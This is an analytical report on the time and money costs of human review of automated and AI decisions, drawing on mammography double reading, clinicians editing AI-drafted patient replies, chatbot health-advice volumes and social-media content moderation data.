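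The consensus meeting keeps this number down. If Norway recalled every woman either reader flagged, the additional recalls would take almost eight person-years, while the meetings take 2.9 person-years.

The second reading costs little money. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, a survey of every radiology department in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), implies a salary of about £119,000 for a consultant, a fully trained specialist. That works out to £95 an hour over the Norwegian study's working year, or £1.60 for a one-minute reading. Second readings for all of Norway would cost around £390,000 a year at British salaries.

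AI has to be very cheap to compete with that. Moger, Nardin and colleagues (2025), in *An economic scenario analysis of implementing artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, modelled the programme over 20 years. At €3 per examination, AI was unlikely to be cost-effective even if it replaced one reader for every woman. At €1, the costs were comparable. AI paid for itself if it reduced interval cancers (those that appear between screening rounds) by 5%. The economic case for AI may therefore depend mainly on finding more cancers, with saved reading time as a minor benefit.

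Hovda and colleagues believe that European screening guidelines and the AI Act currently allow AI to replace at most one of the two readers. The Act's Article 14 is less strict than this reading suggests, and they accept that the oversight rules might later permit AI to read low-risk mammograms alone.

### Second readings of slower scans

Reading a mammogram is about the quickest expert judgement in medicine with good records. A computed tomography (CT) scan takes far longer to read because it consists of many images. In the UK Lung Cancer Screening trial, four radiologists averaged between 7.0 and 12.4 minutes per CT scan, according to *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*. That is ten to eighteen times the mean for a mammogram.

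The same trial tested an arrangement closer to AI assistance, in which a trained radiographer, the professional who normally operates the scanner, acted as a concurrent reader. The radiologists' average reading times fell to between 6.2 and 8.6 minutes. One radiologist saved nearly four minutes a scan and another saved six seconds. The radiologists still spent most of the original time on a case, and these figures exclude the radiographer's time.

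Radiologists in Norwegian hospitals often request a second reading outside screening too. In 2012, they requested one for 39% of CT scans, 47% of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, 24% of X-rays and 16% of ultrasound examinations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?* This took an estimated 20% to 25% of the working hours of consultants, the departments' most expensive staff. Fewer than 10% of departments recorded the discrepancies between readings, so most could not tell what the second readings achieved.

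Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies of what second readings find outside screening. Significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22% of cases. The figures depend on the type of scan and on what counts as a change:

| Examination | Cases | Result of the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| CT of abdominal and pelvic injuries, US | 512 | 30% disagreement; care changed in 2.3% |
| CT of abdomen and pelvis in cancer patients, US | 143 | 17% major disagreement; treatment changed in 3% |
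| Abdominal CT, Norway | 1,071 | clinically important changes in 14% |
| Chest CT, Norway | 1,023 | clinically important changes in 9% |
| Mixed CT, MRI and ultrasound, US | 11,222 | 2.7% of reports should change |
| General X-rays, US | 3,763 | significant disagreement in 3% |
| Emergency head CT, US | 1,081 | clinically significant errors in 0.4% |

The Norwegian rates are high partly because the first radiologist chose which scans to send for a second reading and probably picked the difficult ones, whereas the mixed American sample was random. Asking for help when unsure is a form of selective review, and the higher Norwegian rates are some evidence that radiologists know when they need it.

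These percentages combine the first reader's error rate with the second reader's catch rate, so a hospital can use them to price review without knowing either rate separately. Suppose a second reading takes seven minutes, as for the fastest radiologist in the lung trial, and changes care in 2.3% of cases. Each change then takes about five hours of a consultant's time, or £480. At the 0.4% found for head CT, each change takes more than 31 hours and costs £3,000. These figures are rough because none of the studies timed the readings, but the sixfold difference comes entirely from how often the second reading changes care.

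Some of the changes that double reading produces are also wrong. In a British study of 186 patients who had CT scans of the colon, double reading found 12 cancers, compared with 11 for single reading, but raised the number of false positives from five to ten. In a larger British study of breast MRI, a second reader raised the share of cancers detected from 80% to 91% but lowered the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 88% to 81%. Each false positive leads to the kind of follow-up work that dominates the Norwegian recall figures.

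Second readings by specialists find much more. Yee, in *Second image interpretations change patient management*, describes a 2018 analysis of 29 studies in which specialists' second readings changed patients' care almost 20% of the time. Health Imaging's *Medical center urges others to utilize secondary imaging reads* gives a discrepancy rate of 69% for one American sample of 357 MRI scans. I would not apply either figure to routine review, because many of the American patients needed their cancer staged, which is difficult, and studies of specialist second readings often treat the specialist's opinion as the correct answer. Geijer and Geijer conclude that it may be more efficient to have a specialist read the scan first. The equivalent for AI advice would be to spend the money on a better system instead of a second check.

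How many errors a second reading finds also depends on how reliable the first reader is. In *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, consultants checked 1,250 CT reports by trainees and disagreed with 14% of them, including major discrepancies in 6%. Sign-off on AI advice resembles this supervision if the AI is about as reliable as a trainee. If the AI is as reliable as an experienced radiologist, the lower discrepancy rates found when radiologists check their colleagues' reports are a better guide.

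Review results also depend on whether the reviewer sees the first answer. Geijer and Geijer cite an earlier review of CT studies that found major discrepancies in 2.4% of cases, and fewer when the second reader knew the first report. Knowing the first report may have cleared up some misunderstandings, or it may have led the second reader to accept mistakes. If it led readers to accept mistakes, sign-off will catch fewer errors than independent double reading.

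### The shortage of radiologists

Correcting one patient's care takes five hours of radiologists' time, or £475 at £95 an hour. Where radiologists are scarce, that figure understates the loss, because they could report 43 other scans for the first time in the same five hours. In 2024/25, NHS departments missed their 28-day reporting target for more than a million examinations.

The Royal College of Radiologists calculates that the UK is short of 2,313 full-time consultants, 32% of the number it needs, and expects the shortage to reach 40% by 2030. Over the past five years, the consultant workforce has grown by 3.9% a year and the number of complex scans by 5.9% a year. If second readings took 20% to 25% of consultants' time, as in Norwegian hospitals in 2012, they would use the equivalent of 880 to 1,100 of the NHS's 4,396 consultants.

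Higher pay would not fix this quickly. Training takes nearly six years on average, and there were already eleven applicants per training post in 2025, so the number of posts is what limits supply. In the same year, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze.

Hospitals buy extra capacity instead. In 2025, they spent £362 million on outsourcing, overtime and temporary staff, enough to pay 3,033 consultants and more than double what they spent in 2021. Outsourcing accounted for £241 million of this and covered about 28% of CT scans and 24% of MRI scans. Some of that money buys more hours from the same people, since about three in ten NHS consultants also work part-time for outsourcing companies. Outsourcing also creates review work, and nine in ten heads of department told the Royal College of Radiologists that they were concerned about extra work such as double-checking the outside reports.

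Over half of UK radiology departments use AI to help interpret images, and managers at nearly three-quarters of those say it has had no effect on workload. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they are consistent with the small saving in the Norwegian time study.

Temporary staff supplied 13% of radiologist capacity in western Norway in 2024, according to *Bærekraftig radiologi på Vestlandet* (2025), a report by the regional health authority, Helse Vest. The report projects a gap of 43 radiologist person-years by 2040 if working practices and staffing stay the same. Replacing one of the two readers of each mammogram throughout Norway would free less than a tenth of that time. Helse Vest sees more potential in cutting unnecessary scans, which make up 20% to 50% of all imaging by international estimates.

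In the United States, the strain shows in the time it takes to get a report, which rose by 60% in 2023 and 27% in 2024, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). Hall (2026), in *Study Finds 33 Percent Increase in Radiology Turnaround Times for Medicare Beneficiaries*, reports a larger overall rise for 2024 but an increase of just over 10% for CT. These figures measure delay, so unlike the British ones, they can't be converted into a number of missing radiologists.

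### Pricing a second check in other fields

The radiology records suggest a simple way to estimate a reviewer's time per case:

m + f × F,

where m is the time needed for the check, f the share of cases the reviewer flags and F the follow-up time for each flag. The result then has to be priced at what the reviewer would otherwise have done, which can be worth more than their wage.

For the Illinois clinic, m is ten minutes. If the psychologist questions one plan in ten and each question leads to half an hour with the patient, the average rises to 13 minutes per plan. Lijo's model leaves out the part of this added time that comes from false alarms. In Norwegian breast screening, false alarms took more radiologist time than second readings did.

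Mammography is close to a best case for m because the reader answers a single question about images in a standard format, thousands of times a year. A pension plan or a contract has no standard view that will show the mistake, so checking one probably takes about as long as reading a CT scan, or longer. The graders in OpenAI's GDPval test needed 109 minutes per task. For work like that, halving the checking time saves far more than it does in breast screening, even if the reviewer raises a few more queries.

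The consensus meeting would be easy for other fields to copy. It is a short discussion of only the flagged cases, more than half of which are taken no further. For example, a law firm could have a second lawyer spend five minutes on each query before anyone contacts the client.

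## Telemedicine staffing and the price of a clinician's sign-off

A chatbot's answer to a patient is more like a doctor's email than a mammogram, and hospital software also records how long doctors spend on those emails. Records from telemedicine (care by video, phone or message) therefore give a better estimate of what sign-off on written advice would cost.

An American family doctor earns roughly $120 an hour, or $2 a minute, similar to the £95 an hour for British radiologists. Benefits, malpractice insurance and office costs are extra, so $2 a minute is a low estimate of what a doctor's time costs.

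### Labour costs of remote care

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, video visits at one urgent care service averaged nine minutes and phone visits averaged 7.3 minutes, according to *Patient Characteristics Associated With Phone and Video Visits*. The doctor's time costs $18 for a video visit of that length and about $15 for a phone visit. Message-based visits, in which the patient reports symptoms online and the doctor answers later, are much cheaper. *Patient e-Visit Use and Outcomes for Common Symptoms* puts each one at two to three minutes of a doctor's time, or $4 to $6.

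However, 19% of patients in the same health system sought further care within a week. If each of them had a nine-minute video visit, the average would rise to 4.2 minutes, or about $8.40. The complaints were also common, and most of the patients were under 40. *Effectiveness and safety of asynchronous telemedicine consultations in general practice*, a systematic review, reports a wider range of 2.5 to 10 minutes, or $5 to $20. Six of the studies it covers found that online consultations increased staff workload.

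Requests to renew a prescription often arrive as messages too. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) timed 122 physicians at UC San Diego as they answered patients, in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. Before the hospital introduced AI, a typical message took about 25 seconds to read and 70 to answer, or roughly $3 of a physician's time. If a renewal takes that long, a doctor's approval would use up most of the $4 patients pay for an AI renewal in Utah's pilot. A renewal that requires checking recent blood tests would cost more than the fee.

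These doctors often know the patient already, but a reviewer at a chatbot company would have to read the medical record first. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 17 clinicians spent an average of 3 minutes and 22 seconds per visit reading records, and 18 seconds less when AI summarized the notes for them. Three minutes is a reasonable guess for a careful check of a short answer, if the reviewer has the record.

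### AI drafts and the time they save

Since 2023, several hospitals have tested AI that drafts clinicians' replies to patients. In this form of prior review, a clinician reads the patient's message and the draft, edits or discards the draft, and sends the reply under their own name.

Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks before they were given AI-drafted replies and five weeks after. The average reply took 260 seconds before and 268 seconds after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians started from the draft in only 20% of replies, so the drafts could do little to speed up the rest.

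*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies at a Dutch university hospital in Groningen. Clinicians who kept at least a tenth of the AI draft typically spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for those who started with a blank page. But they spent 53 seconds reading before they began, compared with 34. The total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without. When clinicians opened the draft and then replaced nearly all of it, the reply took 171 seconds. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, presumably when it looked good, so the comparison probably overstates the AI's benefit.

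The San Diego study avoids part of that problem because Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly chose which of 52 volunteers would get the drafts three weeks before the others. Reading time rose by 22% and replies became 18% longer, while writing time did not change significantly.

Drafts also take time to read when nobody needs them. At a New York health system, the software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message. With four unanswered messages for each answered one, spending five seconds on each unneeded draft would cancel that saving.

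In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment*, auditors took 8.8 minutes to check each outpatient mental health note after the fact, close to the ten minutes assumed for the Illinois clinic's treatment plans. With AI recommendations, they took 8.1 minutes and passed slightly more notes. The AI may have swayed their judgement on some items, so automation bias could explain part of the time saved.

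| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Labour cost with AI, at $2 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a patient, Stanford | 260 seconds | 268 seconds | $8.90 |
| Reply to a patient, Groningen | 157 seconds | 153 seconds | $5.10 |
| Reading the record for a visit | 202 seconds | 184 seconds | $6.10 |
| Auditing a mental health note | 526 seconds | 484 seconds | $16.10 |

For short written advice, checking an AI draft has cost about as much as writing the reply. In OpenAI's GDPval test, by contrast, experts needed almost seven hours to do a professional task and less than two hours to assess the result. A patient's message takes a few minutes either way, because the clinician has to read it and think about it even when an AI drafts the answer. At Stanford, clinicians with access to drafts took 118 seconds to read a message before they started to reply. Even if every draft were perfect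 and needed no typing, a reply would still cost about $4, and clinicians would work at most 2.2 times faster than before.

Among the 73 Stanford clinicians who completed both surveys, however, the average mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and exhaustion also fell. A hospital might reasonably pay for these benefits, but they do not let the same staff answer more patients.

### Whether better drafts would help

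The hospital trials used GPT-4 or similar models, which are now far behind the best. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of editing effort, drafts from the record system's built-in AI scored 2.4, while drafts from the hospital's own set-ups of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 1.4 and 1.5. Nobody timed the editing, but clinicians would probably discard fewer drafts now than in 2023.

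How much editing AI drafts still need from clinicians is in dispute. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) drew on 146,000 patient-clinician exchanges and compared AI drafts with replies that experts had written. Without special training, three small models produced drafts in which only about 7% of the content matched the expert's reply. The drafts covered about a quarter of what the expert had said. This method probably overstates the editing needed, because two doctors would also answer the same message differently, and a busy doctor may send a good draft that they would not have written themselves.

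Some of the mismatches do matter. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. To notice the missing question, the physician has to think through the case from the beginning, which takes longer than the few seconds needed to edit the sentence.

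Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the Dartmouth study, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once doctors need to edit less than 30% of the text. A small pilot in China suggests that meeting this threshold may not be enough. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-written reports for patients with chronic illnesses. They changed only 8% of the text and found no serious safety problems. But they rated the time and effort as about the same as writing a report themselves, which typically takes at least 15 minutes, or $30 of a physician's time.

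Zhang and colleagues blame liability, since a doctor who is responsible for every sentence has to verify each one. Lijo's model predicts much the same, because full personal liability makes a missed error so costly to the reviewer that even an accurate draft justifies a long check. But the pilot was very small, and it relied on the physicians' impressions of the time rather than measurements.

The evidence on clinical notes is more favourable to AI. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, a meta-analysis, combines 17 studies that counted the time spent on review and editing. Sixteen found a notable fall in documentation time, and the exception examined replies to patients' messages. The average probably overstates the time saved, because the pattern of results suggests that small studies with disappointing findings went unpublished.

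Notes are easier to check than advice because the clinician was in the room and remembers what the patient said. Fuster-Casanovas, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction* that doctors and nurses at primary care centres in Catalonia spent 15% as long checking an AI-written note as they had spent on the consultation. For a ten-minute visit, that is a minute and a half, which costs $3. They made no edits to 26% of the notes. The analysis left out checks of less than ten seconds, so it provides little evidence of how often people approved a note without reading it. In simulations reviewed in *For the record*, checking took longer, at 4.5 minutes per note.

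The same distinction should hold in other professions. A lawyer can quickly check an AI summary of a meeting they attended, but they have to form their own view of a case to check an AI's advice on whether to settle it.

### What the price of human help includes

Market prices offer a second way to estimate the cost of sign-off. If a company sells AI advice both with and without a professional's help, the price difference should partly reflect the cost of the professional, but it also covers several other things.

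OpenAI offers its health feature to American adults even on ChatGPT's free plan, according to Thurrott's *Health in ChatGPT is Rolling Out to All US Users*. Suppose another app also gives away its AI advice and charges $40 for a video visit with a doctor. The visit's nine minutes of conversation cost $18 in labour. If doctors spend only 60% of their shift with patients and the rest waiting, the labour cost rises to $30, leaving $10 for liability, marketing, administration and profit. A three-minute check of the AI's answer would cost $6 in labour, so the $40 price gap between the AI's advice and a visit overstates the labour cost of a check almost sevenfold.

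At the urgent care service in 2020, patients waited an average of 25 minutes for a video visit and 64 minutes for a phone call. Shorter waits would have required more doctors on duty, some of them idle for part of the day.

Insurance makes medical prices even less informative. American insurers generally base fees on the time and effort they expect from the clinician, according to Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology (Shryock, 2026, *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down*). If AI shortens the work and the fee stays the same, the price no longer reflects the labour. Insurers already pay doctors to review patients' home blood pressure and blood sugar readings, which AI has often analysed first.

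Liability also adds to the price of a sign-off. Pearson says AI prescribing generally has to operate under the physician's malpractice insurance. The doctor then needs payment for the risk as well as the time, even if approval takes ten seconds. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, has begun to test an alternative called the Access Model. It pays technology companies directly for managing chronic illness if their patients reach set health outcomes, and no traditional Medicare physician has to take part. Its payments may eventually show what care costs without routine sign-off.

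Fees for financial advice don't isolate the cost of review, partly because advisers often charge a percentage of the client's savings. For example, if an automated portfolio costs 0.25% a year and one with a human adviser costs 0.65%, the gap is $400 for a client with $100,000 and $4,000 for a client with $1 million, though checking the second plan does not take ten times as long. Advisers also spend much of their time talking to clients, for instance to dissuade them from selling everything after a crash.

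For tax returns, part of the gap exists because people with complicated affairs are more likely to want an accountant and would pay more for the software anyway. Suppose a return costs $80 with software alone and $180 with an accountant who earns $60 an hour and checks it in 40 minutes. The check accounts for $40 of the $100 difference. The company also has to recruit enough accountants for the weeks before the filing deadline and may have little work for them afterwards.

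With legal documents, the bias can go the other way. If access to a lawyer adds $20 a month to a subscription and one subscriber in ten uses it in a given month, the company collects $200 for each consultation, ten times the price gap. In all these fields, the safer estimate of a review's cost is the reviewer's time multiplied by their pay, plus liability.

### How many reviewers a chatbot would need

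A cost of $6 per answer may be bearable for a clinic. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, the supply of doctors becomes the larger problem. The number of full-time reviewers needed is

cases per week × minutes per case ÷ (60 × working hours per week).

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). If each person has one case a week, each review takes three minutes and reviewers work 35 hours a week, the service would need about 429,000 reviewers. At American pay, they would cost $1.8 billion a week, or around $94 billion a year. That is $6 a week for each person, and most of these people are used to paying little or nothing.

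One case per person is a low count, since many people ask several questions. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) speaks of billions of health messages each week. Taking that to mean at least two billion gives these results:

| Cases per week | 1 minute each | 3 minutes each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million (one per person) | 143,000 | 429,000 | 1.4 million |
| 2 billion (one per message) | 952,000 | 2.9 million | 9.5 million |

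The world has roughly 13 million doctors. Spending three minutes reviewing one case per person would occupy 3% of them, and spending three minutes on every message would occupy 22%. At ten minutes per message, the share would be nearly three-quarters. A sensible system would probably need a share closer to 3%, because a reviewer could read a whole conversation at once. These figures cover a single company's chatbot, and they leave out holidays, sick leave and the need to match reviewers to the patient's language and country.

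The patient messages that clinicians already handle offer another comparison. Fierce Healthcare's *Patient portal messages doubled since 2020, study finds* reports that 140 million Americans had an active record with the software supplier Epic in 2025. They sent 2.5 messages each that year, up from about one in 2020, according to AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery*. That is 350 million messages a year, only slightly more than the number of people who consult ChatGPT about health in a week. An editorial published with the study warns that clinicians without time set aside for messages will have to answer them after hours, or some patients may go without a reply.

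Demand is also growing much faster than any medical workforce. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* put the weekly number at over 230 million. At three minutes a case, the increase by July would have required another 100,000 reviewers. If growth continued at that pace, twice as many reviewers would meet demand for less than a year and a half.

Reviewers would also have to be available where and when people ask for health advice. People in underserved rural parts of the United States send nearly 600,000 health messages a week, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Reviewing these messages alone, at three minutes each, would take about 860 full-time doctors, and these areas are already short of doctors. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which analyses 3.4 million American ChatGPT conversations, finds that the share about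 health peaks at around five and six in the morning. If doctors had to review answers before they were sent, some would have to work nights, or the answers would have to wait until doctors started work.

### Information, diagnosis and prescribing

No existing rule requires a clinician to review all of a chatbot's health answers. People already get general health information from chatbots without such review, much as they do from websites and books. Sign-off applies to acts that the law reserves for licensed people, such as diagnosis and prescribing. OpenAI describes its health product as "supporting, not replacing, care from clinicians", which classes it as a source of information rather than a provider of those licensed services.

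*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that Americans use chatbots both to diagnose themselves and to understand their lab results. A single conversation can do both. Someone may ask what a high reading on a thyroid test means, which is a request for information, and then describe their symptoms and ask whether they have a thyroid disorder. A physician who answered the second question would be making a diagnosis.

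Some questions, such as how to compare health insurance plans or handle a claim, clearly need no doctor. Axios reports 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance. That is less than 1% of the number of people who ask about health, so excluding these questions would hardly reduce the reviewers' work. Their workload depends almost entirely on how the rules treat questions about symptoms and test results.

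If one person in ten received an answer that counted as a diagnosis or a prescription, 30 million cases a week would need review. At three minutes each, that would take 43,000 doctors, about a third of 1% of the world's total. At ten minutes, it would take 143,000. Review on that scale is conceivable, though it would take those doctors away from other patients. Prescriptions are easy to identify, because a pharmacy will not dispense the drug without one. But with a diagnosis, the company has a strong incentive to have its chatbot say "this could be" instead of "you have", which gives the patient nearly the same advice and avoids the cost of the review.

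## Labour records from content moderation

Social media companies reached the scale of today's chatbots years ago, and they don't have a person approve every post. Software makes most of the decisions about which posts break the rules, and people check some of them. This work, called content moderation, has probably produced the largest record of people checking machine decisions. *Trading nuance for scale?* analyses 439 million decisions by eight platforms and finds that software made the vast majority.

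### How platforms divide the work

When someone uploads a video, software typically compares it with known illegal material and scores how likely it is to break each rule. If the score is above a high threshold, the platform removes the video automatically. If the score is low, the video stays up. Uncertain cases join a queue for human review, along with posts that users have reported. The software can sort the queue by likely harm and reach. A moderator then removes each post, restricts it or leaves it up.

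Users who disagree with a decision can appeal to the platform, and in the EU they can also take the dispute to an independent body. Quality checkers re-examine a sample of decisions. Platforms therefore combine selective review, retrospective review and sampling audits, and use very little prior review.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) examines a full day of public tweets from September 2022. Its figures imply about 98 million original tweets that day in the eight languages it covers. The paper assumes that a moderator reads 100 tweets an hour and earns $20 an hour. At those rates, having one person read each tweet would cost $7.1 billion a year, more than Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.1 billion.

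Ranking the tweets first makes review affordable. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that software scored as most likely to be hateful, and reading only those would cost around $230 million a year. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a more careful system in which three moderators read each tweet, starting with those that combined a high score with a large audience. This system could prevent 80% of users' exposure to hate speech for 7.9% of revenue, or about $400 million. The simulation assumes that moderators act soon after a tweet appears.

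### What the European reports show

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish moderation data twice a year. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The table gives TikTok's latest figures, as summarized in an e-commerce newsletter (Drecksler, 2026), and some calculations based on them.

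| TikTok in the EU, January to June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts removed | 104 million |
| Removed without human review (94.1%) | 97.9 million |
| Other removals | 6.1 million |
| Human moderators | 3,738 |
| Other removals per moderator | 1,640 |

The last row works out to about 15 removals per working day, which would take nine minutes at 36 seconds each. Moderators must do much more than that. The figures exclude posts they review and leave up, as well as time spent on appeals, audits and training, so they are only a lower limit on the number of decisions each moderator makes.

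TikTok's automated decisions were correct 97.6% of the time in the second half of 2025, according to company figures reported by Social Media Today. If the remaining 2.4% were wrong and the rate stayed the same, software wrongly removed about 2.3 million posts in the first half of 2026. The true number would be higher if TikTok counts a removal as correct whenever nobody successfully appeals.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure, with less than 0.1% of content on Facebook and Instagram removed by mistake. But Meta divides its mistakes by everything people post, including harmless content that nobody considered removing. Nightingale puts the mistakes at more than 52 million in the third quarter of 2025. Comparing Meta with TikTok would require dividing that number by Meta's removals. A company selling AI advice could make its system look safer in the same way,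 by dividing its dangerous answers by a total that includes billions of trivial ones.

Outside reviewers disagree with the platforms far more often. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved cases. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them, according to Euronews (2026).

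These percentages suggest that the platforms' own appeals let many mistakes through, but they are not error rates for moderation as a whole, because people mostly dispute decisions that look wrong. Very few cases reach the Appeals Centre. It received 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, while TikTok's error rate implies about 200 times as many wrongful removals on TikTok alone.

Averages for a whole platform can also hide large differences between languages. Tonneau and colleagues' simulated system prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate speech on average when it used the moderator numbers that X (formerly Twitter) reported in 2023. It achieved meaningful reductions in English, French and German but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "effectively unmoderated". A rule that only requires human review would not prevent this, because all of these languages had some moderators.

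### Pay, pace and psychological harm

A moderator who earns $20 an hour and reviews 100 posts an hour costs 20 cents per decision. The wage is close to the minimum of $18 to $22 that Facebook set for its American contract moderators in 2019. The pace is probably slower than on real platforms, because Tonneau and colleagues chose assumptions meant to overstate the cost. A family doctor's check of a chatbot's answer costs $6, thirty times as much.

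Wages in poorer countries can be far lower, and the client may pay much more than the reviewer earns. In 2021, OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama under three contracts worth around $200,000 in total. Sama's Kenyan staff labelled disturbing texts to help make OpenAI's chatbot safer. OpenAI believed it was paying $12.50 an hour per worker, but one worker said he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour, according to TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*.

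The same worker described colleagues becoming withdrawn after days of reading about incest and bestiality. Sama said its staff could see a therapist alone or in a group at any time, but PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave* reports that workers had access only to group sessions. These accounts show that the work can do serious harm, but not how common that harm is. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit over the mental health of its American moderators. The settlement covered about 11,000 people, which works out to roughly $4,700 each before legal fees, or 235 hours' pay at $20 an hour.

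The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to publish pay, contract spending or staff turnover, so the full cost of a decision can only be estimated. If moderators spend half an hour of each eight-hour shift on counselling and recovery breaks, and leave after a year that begins with a month of training, the cost of a decision rises by about 16%, from 20 cents to 23. Platforms can easily afford this, but the wage bill does not include the harm moderators suffer.

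Most reviewers of AI advice would not face this problem. Contracts are unlikely to harm the lawyer who checks them, but someone who reads conversations about suicide all day is doing much the same job as a content moderator.

### Language models compared with moderators

Automatic removal is difficult when violations are rare. On average, 0.29% of tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' sample were hateful. If a model caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, it would correctly flag 261 out of 100,000 tweets and wrongly flag 997, so nearly four out of five flagged tweets would not be hateful.

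Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, without giving it any examples. It found a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of what it flagged was not hateful. Older specialized models made similar mistakes. They often flagged insults that didn't attack a protected group, or posts that quoted hate speech in order to criticize it. Current models are more capable, but a better model can't fully resolve cases on which people disagree. The three native speakers who labelled each tweet reached only moderate agreement, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

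*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compares models with professional reviewers at brand safety, the task of finding content that advertisers don't want to appear beside. The professionals were more accurate overall, especially on complicated cases. In two categories, however, including one on children, Google's Gemini models found at least as large a share of the unsuitable material as the professionals did. The models did best on cases that need little context, which supports giving people the complicated ones.

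Moderation that combines people and software still misses some unsafe posts and acts against some safe ones. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers independently judged posts from Bluesky, a social network moderated this way. They considered 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe. Of the posts that Bluesky had acted against, they considered about one in six safe.

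A cheaper model does not need to match people on every post if its likely mistakes can be identified. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a system to predict when a model's moderation decision is wrong. A case goes to a person when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of review. This method balanced accuracy and cost better than existing measures of a model's uncertainty.

### The staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

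Platforms are now shifting much more of this work to AI. TikTok's EU moderation staff fell by 41% between October 2024 and the first half of 2026, though it grew by 64 people in the last six months of that period. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that dismissed workers are fighting the cuts. Meta's EU staff fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to 5,900 in the next report, according to a summary by Drecksler (2026). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI already did half of Meta's content review in June.

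In *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, the journalist Israel (2026) describes hundreds of layoffs in Ireland and Spain and says that the companies moved part of the work elsewhere, so machines did not take all of the lost jobs.

The effect on errors is disputed. Meta employees told the Guardian that the new systems misunderstand nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some of the remaining teams have half their former staff, and users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports both accounts in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

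Both could be true. Suppose that a tenth of human moderators' mistakes occur in smaller languages. If AI made 50% more mistakes than humans in those languages and 20% fewer in all others, total mistakes would still fall by 13%. Employees who handle the smaller languages would see the system get worse while Meta's average improved. Comparing error rates for each language before and after the cuts could settle the question.

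The published trends do not show whether Meta's cuts to its EU staff made moderation worse. The company's count of wrongful removals rose by more than 100% in the last quarter of 2025, before the cuts, which came between March and the next report. User reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose by almost 38% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which might mean that more of it escaped detection. But user reports fell in every major category on Facebook, where Meta was making the same changes.

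### Human review of flagged chatbot conversations

Chatbot companies have begun to moderate private conversations too. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child abuse material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. For suspected child abuse images, OpenAI describes a procedure much like a social network's, in which software flags and temporarily removes the material, then a human moderator decides whether to delete it permanently and report it.

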